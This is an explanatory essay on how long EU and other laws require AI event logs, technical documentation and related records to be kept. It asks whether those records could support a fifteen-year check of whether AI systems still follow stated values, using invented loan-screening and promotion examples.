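# How long the law keeps AI records, and whether that could support a fifteen-year check of values

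## What AI records are and how retention periods work

Companies and public bodies that build or use artificial intelligence keep records of it, partly because the law requires them to and partly for their own use. A retention rule sets how long someone must keep a record or how soon they must delete it. These rules differ in what they cover and how they count time, and those details determine whether evidence from one decade still exists in the next.

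Suppose that in 2050 people want to know whether the systems that allocate credit, sort job applicants or guide medical care still respect values their society wrote down in 2035. They would need evidence of how such systems behaved in 2035, and probably in the years between. The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act, will make companies keep some of it. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are those in certain categories, such as hiring. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page reproduces the rule that companies must keep these systems' automatic logs for at least six months. The EU AI Act's *Article 18* sets ten years for the file on how a company built and tested such a system. Both duties start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the category. Both periods are shorter than fifteen years, but the evidence could still exist in 2050.

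### The log, the documentation and the model

In an invented example, a software company sells a bank a system that screens personal loan applications. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider because it develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and the bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The system scores each application between 0 and 1, the bank refuses anything below 0.45, and a loan officer confirms or overturns each refusal.

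While the system runs, it automatically records what happens in an event log. An entry might contain the date and time (14 March 2035, 10:42), an application number (88213), the applicant's income, debts and postcode, the model version (4.2), the score (0.38), the recommendation to refuse, and a note that officer 17 confirmed it at 10:43. These fields are invented, and the Act does not prescribe any for a loan screener. The European Commission's *Article 12* page, which carries the text of the logging duty, lists purposes the log must serve, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification.

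With a year of entries, a reader in 2050 could work out refusal rates by district, but the reasons for the refusals would be harder to find. A score of 0.38 could come from the applicant's debts or from the postcode, and the entry would look the same. The log also contains little about human involvement. It shows that officer 17 confirmed the refusal within about a minute, but not whether officer 17 read the application. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes current logs as centred on inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors, but argues that many serious failures lie in how people delegate to a system and oversee it.

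Technical documentation is the file in which a provider describes how it designed, trained and tested a system and what the system is for. The EU AI Act's *Annex IV* requires it to include, among other things, the intended purpose, the main design choices with their rationale, what the system optimises for, a general description of the training data, measures of potentially discriminatory impacts, and signed and dated test reports. For the loan screener, the file might record that the company trained the model to predict default within 24 months and kept the postcode as an input because removing it reduced accuracy by two points. It might also record that approval rates for men and women differed by 1.5 percentage points in a test on 3 February 2035.

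For someone studying values, the line about the postcode may be the most useful thing in any of these records, because it preserves both a trade-off and the reason for it. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), similarly notes that documentation helps people find out whose interests developers considered.

But the file describes the system as its provider understood it. If the provider compared men with women but never compared districts, the file contains no district figures. It also contains nothing about application 88213 or any other real application made after the tests. The provider may also lack some of the relevant information itself. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on the design of a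 hiring system that relies on another company's general-purpose AI model. Such a model can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. They conclude that gaps in what the model's maker discloses can leave the provider without enough evidence to show compliance. The same information would be missing for anyone reading the file in 2050.

People could run the model itself again, which neither file allows. To do so they would need the model weights, the trained numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. With the weights of version 4.2 and working software around them, a researcher could resubmit application 88213, change only the postcode, and see whether the score climbs past 0.45. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between controls, such as documentation,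 which establish accountability and traceability, and testing, which gives empirical evidence of how a system behaves. If the model survives, researchers can go beyond the results in an old test report and run new tests, including tests for problems that nobody had thought of in 2035.

The weights alone hold no usable record of who applied, where the bank set its cut-off, or how often officers overturned a refusal. A researcher who had the model but no log would have to test it on invented applicants.

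Record-keepers do not always treat the model itself as a record. The National Archives of Australia, in a position statement updated in September 2026, lists the common types of AI record as outputs, prompts and other inputs, source datasets, logs, and administrative records such as design documents. The list does not include the trained model. By contrast, Audit AI, a commenter cited by NTIA, wanted developers to keep at least enough to retrain the model, including the dataset, the training schedule and the random seed. Annex IV requires much less; for the training data, it requires only a description.

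### The five parts of a retention rule

Any retention rule has to specify five things: which record it covers, who holds that record, what event starts the retention period, how long the period lasts, and what can shorten or extend it. The University of Edinburgh (2024) uses a similar list for its retention schedules, which should name the area that creates or holds the records, describe them, and give a minimum retention period and the event that triggers disposal. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, reviewed the European Commission's common retention list and called on the Commission to explain the reason for each period and state clearly when each one starts (EDPS, 2023).

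Whether a retention rule covers a file can depend on how people use it as well as on what it is. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) decides when federal agencies may destroy records. Under its August 2026 memo, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a log of employees' AI use does not become a federal record merely because the AI system retains it. It does become one if, for example, the agency's security department captures the log and uses it to investigate an employee. If a similar rule applied to the bank, it might cover entry 88213 only if the applicant complained and somebody retrieved the file.

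Different organisations may hold the records of a single AI system. If a bank runs the loan screener on its own servers, the software company may never see the log, and a law requiring the company to keep the logs it controls would not preserve it. The weights may be held by the software company or by a third firm that licensed the model to it. A researcher in 2050 could easily need records from all three, and each would have to have survived or passed its files to an organisation that did.

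*What starts the clock.* NARA's *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025) distinguishes retention periods that start when someone creates or receives the record from those that start with an event, such as the closing of a case. The UK National Archives' *Dispose of information you no longer need* page lists the opening or closure of a file and the last entry in a database as common starting points. The starting point can matter more than the number of years. Suppose a five-year rule applies to the log entry of March 2035. If the period starts when the system writes the entry, it ends in March 2040. If the bank had approved the loan and the customer had repaid it in June 2041, a period starting at repayment would end in June 2046. If the period starts when the bank retires the system, and the bank does so in 2044, it ends in 2049. These end dates span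 nine years, and all of them fall before 2050.

The length of a retention period is often given as a number, but it can also be a phrase, which leaves room for judgement. NARA tells agencies to use the instruction "destroy when no longer needed" sparingly, because it leaves the decision to individual users, who often hoard records or destroy them too early as a result.

Records kept past their retention date are usually kept because of a lawsuit, audit or investigation. Under NARA's *Implementing Schedules* guidance, an agency that receives a court order can extend a retention period without asking first, as long as it notifies the archives within 30 days. Agencies can also destroy some records early, for instance when their physical condition is so bad that they endanger health. None of these exceptions depends on a record's historical interest. If the log entries that survive to 2050 are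 the ones that ended up in court, they will be a skewed sample of what the loan screener did.

### Minimum and maximum periods

A minimum retention period forbids deleting records before a certain date, while a maximum period requires deleting them by a certain date. A bank that still had its 2035 records in 2050 would be complying with a ten-year minimum but violating a ten-year maximum. If the law sets only a minimum, and it is shorter than fifteen years, whoever holds the records decides whether to keep them long enough for a fifteen-year check.

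In practice, the holder may have scheduled a record's deletion long before the legal minimum expires. The UK National Archives advises organisations to make disposal as automatic as possible by building it into their digital systems, and the National Archives of Australia wants agencies to configure AI assistants to purge their chat logs routinely. If a bank set the loan screener to delete logs automatically at the legal minimum, the 2035 log would be deleted on schedule without anyone considering whether to keep it.

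A rule can also combine a minimum and a maximum, giving a window within which the holder must delete the record. NARA offers agencies several such flexible forms but warns them not to use an open-ended minimum for records that contain private personal information, since they might then keep the information longer than privacy law allows. It also warns against using a maximum that permits early destruction for records that the public needs to hold government to account. The guidance covers US federal agencies, not banks, but the two warnings would be awkward to apply together to the loan log, because it contains people's incomes and debts and is also the main evidence of how the system treated them.

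European data-protection law favours deletion but usually sets no fixed period. Under its storage limitation rule, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The Irish Data Protection Commission's page *How long should personal data be held* notes that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives no specific periods for different types of data. Each organisation has to set its own, taking account of any other law that applies to it. The European Commission's page *For how long can data be kept* says that data should generally be kept for the shortest time possible, with an exception for archiving in the public interest and for scientific or historical research. A study of how lending systems treated people in 2035 might well qualify, but the exception only permits longer storage, so somebody would have to want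 the log for that purpose before the bank deleted it.

### Value adherence, and who moved

Value adherence is how closely a system's decisions follow a written, dated statement of values. Without a written statement, readers in 2050 would be comparing the system with their own guess at what people believed in 2035. They would also need the date to know which version applied.

Suppose the bank adopted a statement on 1 January 2035 that commits it to refuse nobody because of the district they live in and to have a person consider every refusal. Checking the first commitment requires the postcode experiment, which needs a model that still runs. If changing the postcode alone reverses 4 percent of refusals, the other 96 percent conform on that point. Checking the second commitment depends on the log, which holds little more than officer 17's confirmation. None of the three kinds of record has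 to contain the statement itself. Annex IV requires providers to describe risks to fundamental rights and explain some of their trade-offs, but not to state the values the system should respect.

The question about 2050 also contains the word "still", which requires a baseline, an earlier standard or measurement to compare later behaviour against. If the bank's system in 2050 reverses 9 percent of refusals when the postcode changes, it plainly breaches the 2035 text. To tell whether it has got worse, we also need the earlier figure of 4 percent, which is available only if somebody measured it at the time or kept what was needed to measure it later.

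Even a good measurement of change doesn't show whether the system departed from the standard or society revised the standard and the system followed. For example, by 2050 the loan screener might refuse far more people in a low-lying district than it did in 2035. The software company may have retrained the model in 2043 on data that included flood losses, and the model picked up the pattern without anyone at the bank noticing. Or the legislature may have debated flood risk in 2042 and decided that lenders could take it into account, after which the bank amended its statement and the company changed the model to match. The logs and the scores for adherence to the 2035 text could be identical in both cases.

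To tell the histories apart, a reader would need the amended statement, its date, evidence that the people who amended it had the authority to do so, and a dated account of the change to the model. Technical documentation could supply that account, since Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes over the system's life. The rest would have to come from the bank's own papers and public archives.

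The order of events also matters. If the model changed in 2043 and the bank amended its statement in 2045, the system was in breach for two years. Good records could establish that sequence, but they might never show why the bank amended the statement. People may have thought about flood risk and changed their minds, or they may have got used to what the system was already doing and written it down. In the reverse case, a system that still follows the 2035 text exactly in 2050, after the society has abandoned it, would score perfectly on adherence while applying values that nobody holds any more.

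## Event logs and the six-month minimum

Among the records that could show a reader in 2050 how a system treated people in 2035, only the event log covers individual real cases. It also has the shortest legally required retention period. Article 12 of the AI Act governs what a system must be able to record, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep them. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and changed when these duties start. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the new version, shows that the wording of all three duties is unchanged.

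### Recording over a lifetime

Article 12 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The system must record events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which it may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and supporting the deployer's monitoring of daily operation. A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, the provider should use its risk assessment and the system's intended purpose to decide which data to record.

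The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. Their logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 14(5) normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

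This is the most concrete list of log contents in the Act, but it requires data only on faces that produced a match. If a station camera scans 40,000 faces in a day and flags 12, the log must hold the data for those 12 but need not hold data on the other 39,988. A later reader could find out how many of the 12 matches were wrong, but not whether the system flagged one ethnic group more often than its share of the crowd would predict. A study of equal treatment would need that comparison, though there are good privacy reasons not to store the other 39,988 faces.

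Article 12 requires a system to log events throughout its "lifetime", but it does not set how long anyone must keep the logs. Suppose a company uses an AI system to recommend staff for promotion from March 2035 to March 2044 and deletes each log entry after six months. The system logs events for all nine years, as Article 12 requires. On the last day, the company holds only the entries since September 2043, which cover about one eighteenth of the period. By late September 2044 it may hold none.

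### Who keeps the log, and for how long

Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only logs under the control of the provider or the deployer, so which of them must keep the logs depends largely on who hosts the system, and sometimes both must. In the hiring system that Punzi and colleagues studied, the maker of the underlying general-purpose model may keep its own record of each request. Neither article covers that record unless the hiring system's provider or the employer controls it.

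Whoever controls a log must keep it for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. For some systems six months is too short. Suppose the company with the promotion system promotes people once a year, in April. If it deletes entries after six months, the April 2035 entries are gone by November. The log never holds two promotion rounds at once, so the company could not use it to notice that the system had started to treat part-time staff worse than it did the year before. Since logs under Article 12 are meant to support monitoring, a period of several years seems the better reading for an annual process. But the Act contains no formula, so the keeper chooses a period and has to defend it if an authority asks.

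In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025) advises organisations to decide how long to keep a record based on why they created it and any other law that applies. In its example, an organisation that keeps a record to make sure a process does not discriminate should keep it for as long as that purpose requires, because someone may have to re-examine old decisions. A company could use this reasoning to justify keeping records for fifteen years or for only one. AESIA also advises that someone authorise and document every destruction. If companies follow that advice, a reader in 2050 might at least find a note of what they deleted and when.

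Neither article specifies when the six months begin. The natural reading is that they run separately for each entry, from when the system writes it. Counting from the system's retirement would require keeping every entry for the rest of the system's life, and nothing in the text supports that.

Both articles apply the six-month minimum unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data-protection law, provides otherwise. Other law can therefore lengthen or shorten the period. The appliedAI Institute reads the exception as a duty to keep logs for whichever period is longer, but the text doesn't require this. A labour statute might require three years for promotion decisions, while the storage limitation rule might lead an employer to delete names early. Data protection is the only field of law that the two articles single out, and it tends to favour deletion, so the exception may shorten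 retention as often as it lengthens it.

Banks and other financial institutions that are subject to EU rules on their internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires, for the period that law sets. The bank with the loan screener is in this group. The software company that built the screener probably is not, so if it hosts the system, the ordinary six-month minimum applies to its copy of the log. The bank and the company could therefore have to keep their copies of the entry for application 88213 for different lengths of time.

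Under Article 21, a public authority that makes a reasoned request can get access to the logs a provider controls, but providers do not have to deposit logs anywhere. If an authority asks in the eighth month, the provider may already have deleted them.

AESIA points out that Annex IV includes test log files in the technical documentation, which providers must keep for ten years. The Act's minimum for logs of decisions about real employees is far shorter.

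### Which systems, and from when

These rules apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as hiring, education and credit assessment. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law. A general-purpose chatbot normally falls outside both groups, even if many people ask it for moral advice, so these articles don't require a log of its answers.

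The provider of an Annex III system can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, which would include most loan screeners and promotion tools.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a face-recognition system that an army shares with a police force would still come under the Act for its police work. The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It excludes research and testing before release too, except tests in real-world conditions.

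Sector-specific law mostly governs AI in cars, trains and aircraft, and the logging articles do not apply to these systems directly. For some other products, the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law protects people well enough to limit certain AI Act duties. It may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 but not those in Article 26, so deployers would still have to keep logs even where the Commission had reduced the provider's duty to do so.

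The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start for stand-alone Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems embedded in products. Both dates fall well before 2035, so the delay removes some early years of logs but not, by itself, the 2035 baseline.

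The exemption for older systems could be a bigger problem. Under Article 111, a system already on the market before the duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer that buys a promotion system in October 2027 and never has it significantly redesigned could still be using it in 2035 with no duty under the Act to log anything. Few AI products are likely to go eight years without a redesign, so this group should be small by then. But these systems would have changed the least, so they would be useful comparisons for anyone studying how the others had drifted.

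### What the technical standards say about duration

Two technical standards are meant to explain how to build such logs. One is the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, and the other is prEN 18229-1, which the European standards body CEN is writing to fit the AI Act. If the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, so the wording of a standard can matter nearly as much as that of the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. Publication is planned for May and June 2027, about six months before the first duties start.

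The draft international standard lets each company set the retention period. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version that went to a vote in November 2025, requires technical documentation to include data retention policies, where they apply, but that requirement does not specify how long the data must be kept. Under the draft's storage clause, as summarised in *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrotechnical association VDE, companies need not keep logs indefinitely and should store long term only those they need for regulatory or legal purposes. This is circular for a company trying to choose an appropriate period, because the Act leaves the period open and the standard refers the company back to the law.

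CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of the European standard, goes further by tying retention to harm. The provider must assess whether the harm from each hazardous situation it has identified is irreversible and, if so, make sure the logs last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even when the person affected is unaware of it. Suppose an employee misses a promotion in 2035 because of discrimination and learns of the discrimination in 2041. If missing the promotion counts as irreversible harm, the log should have lasted at least six years.

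This wording supports long retention better than anything else in the Act's logging articles or the two drafts, but it depends on the provider having identified the hazardous situation. If the system gradually gives more weight to career breaks and nobody in 2035 considers that a hazard, the rule does not extend the retention period.

Keeping logs for longer would not help with events that nobody recorded. The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that the relevance of an event can change over time. Companies can then change what they log, but they cannot go back and record events from earlier years.

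### China's six-month rules

China also sets six-month minimums, but for different records. Its Cybersecurity Law, passed in 2016, requires network operators to monitor and record how their networks run and any security incidents, and to keep the related network logs for at least six months. Under China's measures on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, a service may supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it and the user agreement makes the user's responsibilities clear. The service must then keep logs, including information on who received the content, for at least six months.

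Both periods are minimums, as in the EU. The Chinese network rule is broader in one respect: it applies to network operators, so it covers consumer chatbots that the AI Act's logging articles don't. But a network log may record that someone connected to a chatbot at 21:14 without recording what the chatbot advised. The labelling log identifies people who obtained unlabelled content, which would help to trace a fake video but is of little use for judging how a system treated people.

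### Why a complete log may not settle the question

Suppose the company with the promotion system adopts a statement of values in January 2035 and keeps every log entry until 2050. In the statement, the company promises that a person with the power to overrule the system will consider every recommendation, and that nobody will lose a promotion because of parental leave. The invented entry below largely follows AESIA's list of what the log of a promotion system could contain.

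| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and time | 9 April 2035, 14:06:31 |
| Model version | 3.1 |
| Employee | E-5512 |
| Profile | 7 years' service; last three ratings 4, 4, 3; part-time 2031–2033 |
| Score | 61 (promotion threshold 65) |
| Recommendation | Do not promote |
| Action | User HR-204 accepted, 14:07:10 |
| Justification | Below threshold |
| Discrimination alert | None |

This entry could be useful to a regulator. The CEN draft explains traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Version 3.1 may pass both checks, because if the provider sold a system that marks people down for part-time work, a log showing that it did so is evidence that it conformed to the version sold.

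The first commitment depends on whether HR-204 had the power to overrule the system. The entry shows only that HR-204 accepted the recommendation after 39 seconds. It would be the same whether HR-204 could have rejected the recommendation or management had withdrawn that power a week earlier.

Janssen (2026) gives a general test for this kind of problem in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. He calls the fact to be established a determination, D, and the record E. The record is enough to establish whether D is true only if some procedure *f*, applied to E, gives the correct truth value of D in every case within scope. If two histories produce the same E, but D is true in one and false in the other, no such procedure can exist, and storing E for longer or protecting it against tampering doesn't change that.

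Janssen argues that to pass, a record needs both typing and the relation the answer depends on. Typing connects a recorded event to the category the rule is about. The relation might be whether one thing derived from another, or whether someone's authority was valid at the time. For the first commitment, the record lacks the relation between HR-204 and the authority to overrule at 14:07.

The second commitment lacks both. The profile shows part-time work from 2031 to 2033, but not the reason for it, which could have been parental leave or a degree course, or how it affected the score. If the log had two more fields, one giving parental leave as the reason and one showing that the reduced hours had lowered the score by 6 points, a reader could work out that the employee would otherwise have scored 67 and passed the threshold.

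Even then, the 6 points might be only an estimate. Janssen's argument covers only information flows that a recorder can capture, which excludes what happens inside a model. For a neural network, checking the figure might therefore require rerunning version 3.1. The parental leave field would also add sensitive information to the log and give the company another reason to delete it early.

Janssen presents the test as necessary but not sufficient, since a record can contain the right fields and still be false. A stronger objection is that his argument proves little about real logs. He assumes a "bare" log that records only what action occurred, when, and whether the rules permitted it, so it fails almost by definition. The log that AESIA describes is much richer. Janssen accepts that his criterion may be trivial if the records companies keep already contain the typing and relations. To test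 this, he plans to give the same cases to three panels of experts: one with plain logs, one with logs plus a map of what derived from what, and one with fully typed and connected records. If the first panel does as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion is false or trivial in that setting. His July 2026 report contains no results, so nobody yet knows how often ordinary logs fail. The logical point doesn't depend on the experiment, and the sample entry fails both commitments.

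Janssen also excludes fairness and non-discrimination, because they are properties of many decisions together and his test concerns findings about particular events. Values statements contain many such commitments, and for these a large log can be more useful than any single entry. Suppose the April 2035 round covered 600 men and 400 women, and the company promoted 120 of the men and 60 of the women, or 20 percent against 15 percent. A reader could calculate that gap only if every case had survived and the log recorded each person's sex, which the sample entry does not. The reader would then have to decide whether the gap broke the commitment. If the women had two years' less service on average, some people would call the gap justified and others would attribute it to earlier unfairness. A reader could not settle that disagreement from the log, and could settle it from the company's 2035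 statement only if the statement specified which differences count.

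## Documentation kept for five or ten years

A complete log of the April 2035 promotion round could show that the company promoted men more often than women, but not whether anyone had foreseen the gap and decided to accept it. Such a decision is more likely to appear in the provider's technical documentation, which EU law requires providers to keep for much longer than logs. Under Article 18 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The retention period for makers of large general-purpose models is five or ten years, depending on the record and on which law or code they follow. How much of a system's working life these periods cover depends on when they start.

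### The five items in Article 18

Article 18 covers five kinds of document, and the main one is the technical documentation. Article 11, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires the provider to draw it up before the system goes on sale, in a way that demonstrates compliance, and to keep it up to date. Small companies may provide the required contents in a simplified form, and under the amended Act so may the somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A start-up with a hiring tool could therefore leave a thinner file than a large company whose tool makes the same decisions.

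The provider must also keep the documentation of its quality-management system, which is the written policies and procedures for running development. Under Article 17 these cover, among other things, how and how often the company tests the system, how it manages modifications, and what its managers and staff are responsible for. At the company that makes the loan screener, a procedure might require the head of compliance to approve any change that widens the gap in approval rates between men and women by more than one percentage point. A reader in 2050 would learn that the company monitored this gap and how much a change could widen it without senior approval. The reader might not learn whether the head of compliance ever refused a change, because Article 17 requires policies, procedures and instructions but doesn't mention minutes of decisions made under them.

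The provider must also keep any decisions issued by notified bodies, which are organisations that governments authorise to assess products independently, and the documentation of any changes those bodies approved. These records would give a later reader an outside view of the system. But for most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit, providers assess their own systems, so they will usually have no such records to keep.

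The last item is the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider formally takes responsibility for the system's compliance. It is a short document and contains no reasoning.

If the provider is based outside the EU, its authorised representative in the EU must also keep copies of the technical documentation, the declaration and any certificate for the same ten years. An importer must keep the declaration, any certificate and the instructions for use, which must state the system's intended purpose and, when appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups of people. A representative's copy could be useful in 2050 if the original is gone, though it need not include the quality-management records.

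As with logs, national authorities can ask for these documents, but the provider doesn't have to deposit them anywhere. Article 18 gives researchers no right to see them.

### Where values appear in the technical documentation

Some of the technical documentation required by Annex IV of the EU AI Act would preserve evidence about values, including what the system optimises for. Suppose one lender's system minimises defaults and another's maximises profit per loan. The first might refuse an applicant with an 8 percent chance of default, while the second might offer the same applicant an expensive loan. The event logs would show the two outcomes, and the technical documentation should show that they came from different goals.

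Annex IV also requires information about how people labelled the training data, where relevant. In a hiring system, somebody has to decide which past employees count as good hires. If they choose everyone who stayed for at least three years, the system learns to prefer people who stay, and it may learn to avoid people who leave to care for relatives. Even if nobody at the company thought of this as a value, the description of the labelling would record the choice, and a reader in 2050 might see its significance more easily than the people who made it.

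The test results are useful for a baseline. Besides the test reports, the file must explain why the performance metrics suit the system and state its accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. Annex IV does not list these groups, so the provider's choice of them is evidence of which differences people worried about in 2035.

Some of what a reader would want falls outside the list:

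- Annex IV requires information about the test data and its main characteristics, but not the data. Someone who doubted a reported gap of 1.5 points could not repeat the test from the file alone.
- It requires a description of how the provider will monitor the system after sale, including the monitoring plan. It does not require the results of that monitoring.
- The provider must record trade-offs in the technical solutions it adopted to comply with the Act. A purely commercial trade-off, such as lending less to young people because their loans are small, would appear only if the provider treated it as a key design choice.
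- The bank's own settings, such as its cut-off of 0.45, may not be in the software company's file at all.

The provider also has little reason to dwell on doubts or a colleague's objection to the design, because it writes the file to show an authority that the system complies. The signed and dated test reports are probably the most trustworthy part, because a named person is responsible for them and someone else may be able to check them against the test logs while the reports and logs still exist. The rationale for a design choice is harder to check. A company may have kept the postcode because it raised profits but written that it did so for accuracy, and both reasons could be true.

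### If the provider goes bankrupt

A small software company may not stay in business for ten years, so Article 18 requires each member state to set conditions for keeping the documents available if a provider or authorised representative established there goes bankrupt or ceases its activity early. The Act doesn't prescribe those conditions, so one country could make the liquidator store the file while another could have an authority take it over. Whether a 2035 file survives may therefore depend on where its provider had its registered office.

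Suppose the loan-screener company put its system on the market on 1 March 2035 and goes bankrupt in June 2039. The national rule only has to cover the remaining period of about five years and eight months, so a liquidator who has followed the rule could destroy the documents in March 2045.

The rule is weaker for providers based outside the EU. An American company is not established in a member state, so if it fails, no national rule under Article 18 applies to the company itself. The authorised representative's copy then matters most. But the representative holds it under a mandate from the provider, and Article 22 does not cover what happens to that mandate when the provider ceases to exist.

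A bankruptcy could also separate records that only make sense together. A buyer might want the customer contracts and the model but not the old test reports. Article 18 protects the reports for the rest of the period, but it doesn't require anyone to keep them with the model they describe.

### A period that starts at market entry

The ten years run from when the provider places the system on the market or puts it into service, regardless of when its use ends. Suppose the bank uses the loan screener for twelve years, from March 2035 to March 2047. The duty to keep the file ends in March 2045. For the last two years, the system could still be refusing applicants while the provider is free to delete the documentation of its design.

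A provider that still supports the system would be unwise to delete the file. Article 21 requires it to give an authority the documents needed to demonstrate conformity on a reasoned request, and sets no end date for that duty. An authority might well argue that a provider cannot destroy proof of compliance while customers are still using the product. But a company that deleted the documents after ten years could point to Article 18, which sets how long they must be kept. The risk of deletion is greatest for systems that the provider no longer sells or supports but that customers still run.

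Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to state the system's expected lifetime, but Article 18 does not link the retention period to that figure. A provider can therefore tell a bank that the screener should last twelve years and still plan to delete its documentation after ten.

Because the end date is fixed, later records also have to be kept for less time. If the provider retrains the loan screener in 2043 on data that include flood losses, it has to keep its description of that change only until March 2045, whereas it has to keep the original 2035 design for the full ten years. Someone who wanted to know when and why a system moved away from its starting point would depend most on the later records.

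It is also unclear when software that a company sells repeatedly enters the market. The Act defines placing on the market as first making a system available in the EU. EU product law generally treats each physical item made in series as entering the market separately, so a washing machine that leaves the factory in 2041 has its own date even if the model is from 2035. A provider might give one bank access to version 4.2 in 2035 and another bank access to the same version in 2041. If the system enters the market only once, the ten years end in 2045 for both. If each supply counts separately, the provider has to keep the file until 2051. The Act has no special rule for identical copies, and the answer could affect how long the file must be kept more than the number of years in Article 18 does.

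### Updates and substantial modification

Most AI systems change often, so an updated system may no longer count as the one that entered the market years earlier. Under the Act, this depends on whether the update is a substantial modification, which excludes changes the provider planned in its initial assessment. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, so it probably also needs its own file, kept for its own ten-year period, although Article 18 does not address this directly.

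The loan screener had reached version 4.2 by March 2035. Suppose the company first sold version 1.0 in May 2029. If it planned all the updates since then, they are changes to a single system, and the duty to keep the file ends in May 2039. The company would then have to keep the test report of 3 February 2035 for four years and three months. If version 4.2 was instead a substantial modification that entered the market on 1 March 2035, the company would have to keep the same report for just over ten years.

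Official guidance does not yet settle which updates count as substantial modifications. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on compliance duties will follow. A month later, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, described guidelines on substantial modification as still in preparation. The paper works through cases that those guidelines will have to resolve.

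In one of them, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate it. He finds several smaller changes harder to classify:

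- The retailer uses the system for all its job openings instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the model regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift performance across demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly changes the system's accuracy.

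Any of these could alter how the system treats people. Annual retraining might move approval rates for women by half a percentage point each time. No single change would look important, but after twelve years the total could be six points. If the provider had planned the retraining from the start, none of those changes would be a substantial modification, and the ten-year period would still run from when the system first entered the market.

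Schnurr points out that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the initial assessment, because a broader one means fewer later changes need a new assessment. A provider that plans for many kinds of update avoids repeated assessments but also, perhaps without intending to, shortens the time it must keep its later records.

Records can also omit a change. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to detect deterioration afterwards. The monitoring system sets its alert thresholds partly by the risk score. If the provider of the scoring system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, the monitoring system may perform worse although nobody has modified it. Annex IV covers changes a provider makes to its own system, so the monitoring system's file could show no change when its behaviour changed.

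If a customer makes the substantial modification, the customer becomes the provider. Suppose the bank reworks the loan screener in 2041 so that it also decides which customers to pursue for unpaid debts. The bank must then document the modified system, and under Article 25 the software company is no longer the provider of that system. The company must give the bank enough technical documentation to assess compliance, but the Act is unclear about whether the company must also keep its own 2035 file. If the company sold the same version to other banks that didn't modify it, its duty continues for those systems. If the bank was its only customer, the company might conclude that the duty had ended after six years.

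Even during the ten years, a provider may not have to keep old versions of its documentation. Article 11 requires the provider to keep the documentation up to date, and Article 18 requires it to keep "the technical documentation referred to in Article 11", but neither expressly requires it to keep old versions. A provider could replace the 2035 test report with a 2040 report and argue that the current file is complete. The description of changes should record that the system changed, but it need not preserve the old figures. A careful company would keep every version, and an authority might insist on it, but the only explicit EU rule on keeping old versions is in a voluntary code for a different group of companies.

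### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

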